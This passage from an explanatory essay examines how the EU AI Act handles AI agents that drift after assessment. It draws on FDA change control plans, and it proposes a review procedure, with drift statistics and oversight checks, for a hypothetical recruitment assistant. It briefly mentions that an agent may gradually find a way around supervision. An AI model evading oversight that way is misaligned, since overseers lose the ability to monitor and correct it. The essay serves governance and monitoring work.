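Nannini and colleagues argue that some high-risk agents can't meet the Act's requirements at all. They distinguish behaviour that varies within planned limits from behaviour that moves beyond them. Switching between documented tools does not substantially modify an agent if the provider tested and documented this behaviour. If the agent updates its own model from customers' data and the provider did not plan for that, the change may require a new assessment.

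The hardest case is an agent that gradually develops new behaviour without a clear update. It might build up memories that alter its decisions, combine tools in ways nobody tested, or find a way around supervision. The usual EU product test depends on a distinct event, such as a software update. Nannini and colleagues see this mismatch as the deepest tension in the current rules.

The Act requires logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after launch. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider that can't detect when its agent has moved outside the assessed limits can't show that the agent still meets these requirements. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't lawfully go on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, which gives providers of recruitment agents more time to solve the problem.

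The conclusion applies only to drift that the provider can't trace, not to every agent that adapts. Nannini and colleagues propose that providers regularly save a record of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with that of the assessed version, and start a review when the difference passes a set limit. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet have mature methods for evaluating such agents.

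Setting the limit is partly a statistical problem, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an employer keeps 200 invented job applications for testing, and the assistant shortlisted 30% of them when it was assessed. If the decisions vary independently, later results would usually fall between about 24% and 36% by chance alone. A result of 33% would be unremarkable, but 45% would need an explanation. The employer should also check which applications are shortlisted, since the assistant could choose quite different ones while the percentage stays the same.

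Before any of this, Nannini and colleagues want providers to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it affects. This is a sensible starting point because these facts largely determine which laws apply. The staff assistant's inventory would gain an entry at stage 3, when the assistant first affects job applicants. The vendor can't complete the inventory alone, because the employer adds the connections, and the inventory needs updating whenever those connections change.

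### Planned changes to medical software

American medical device law has a more developed way to handle expected changes. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes specified in it without a new application. Congress created this option in 2022, according to a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs.

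*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that a plan has three main parts: a description of the intended modifications, the methods the manufacturer will use to make and test them, and an assessment of their effects. The plan doesn't give the manufacturer general permission to let the device learn by itself, add new uses or freely replace the model.

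Fibresolve helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Its manufacturer retrained it under an authorised plan, described in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. The new version had to meet the same targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The plan kept patients from appearing in both the training and test data, and required the manufacturer to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse for particular groups of patients.

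Few AI-enabled medical devices have an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024, with plans for 28 of 168 devices. The two studies apparently counted different sets of devices, but plans were uncommon in both. Dabek and colleagues suspect that unidentified barriers limit their use. One may be that manufacturers can't predict their updates well enough to specify them years ahead.

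The AI Act takes a similar approach to changes that a provider foresaw. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give when describing them. For recruitment software, the provider would also write and judge the plan itself, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. EU guidelines could reduce this weakness by requiring specific tests and limits for each planned change, so that a provider couldn't simply write that it "may update the model from time to time".

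### A review procedure for the staff assistant

The employer could handle stages 3 to 5 fairly simply by having a reviewer outside the recruitment team examine certain changes before they take effect. The table covers the case where the high-risk duties already apply.

| Event | Who reports it | What the reviewer asks | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to recruitment records (stage 3) | IT department | Does the assistant now have a high-risk use, and who is the provider? | The request, the data involved and the vendor's current statement of purpose |
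| New model (stage 4) | Vendor | Did the assessment plan for this, and does the new model pass the tests? | Both model versions and their results on the same test applications |
| Access to email and calendar (stage 4) | IT department | What new mistakes could the assistant make? | Permissions before and after, and results of security tests |
| Approvals turned off (stage 5) | Recruitment manager, with an automatic alert | Is human oversight still adequate? | Settings log, reasons for the change and samples of the assistant's decisions |
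| Three months since the last full check | Reviewer | Have small changes added up? | Comparison with the version originally assessed |

At stage 3, the IT department would delay the connection until the reviewer had determined who the provider was. If the vendor had excluded recruitment, the employer could ask the vendor for a version assessed for that use, take on the provider's duties itself, or give up the comparisons. Giving up the comparisons may be the most realistic option for a firm that can't get the vendor's technical documents.

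The two changes at stage 4 should happen one at a time. If the new model and the email access arrived together and the assistant began to invite the wrong people, the employer would struggle to tell which change caused the problem. It could first test the new model with the old permissions, then add email. The vendor's contract should require advance notice of model changes so that the employer can test them before they take effect.

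Stage 5 needs the most careful review. Nannini and colleagues describe the "rule of 2", a check that Spain's data protection authority has adopted. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. The assistant would combine all three, since it reads CVs from strangers, has access to applicants' records and sends emails without a recruiter's approval.

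The earlier documents determine who has to reassess the assistant at this point. If the employer became the provider at stage 3 and its assessment relied on recruiters approving every email, it would probably need a new assessment before turning approvals off. If the vendor is still the provider and its assessment covered unsupervised use, the employer may only be using a setting the vendor planned for. If the vendor's assessment required approvals, turning them off could make the employer the new provider.

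AESIA notes that a provider must keep its declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years, so it makes sense to keep the supporting test results for as long. Invented job applications also help, because the employer can store them that long without keeping real applicants' personal data.

None of these reports would cover the warehouse rota, because nobody there changed a setting. The employer could add an automatic alert for the first time the assistant opens a new kind of sensitive file, such as an appraisal, and pause the task until the reviewer has checked it. The alert couldn't show whether the assistant was scoring employees or looking up a phone number, but the reviewer would know which task to examine.
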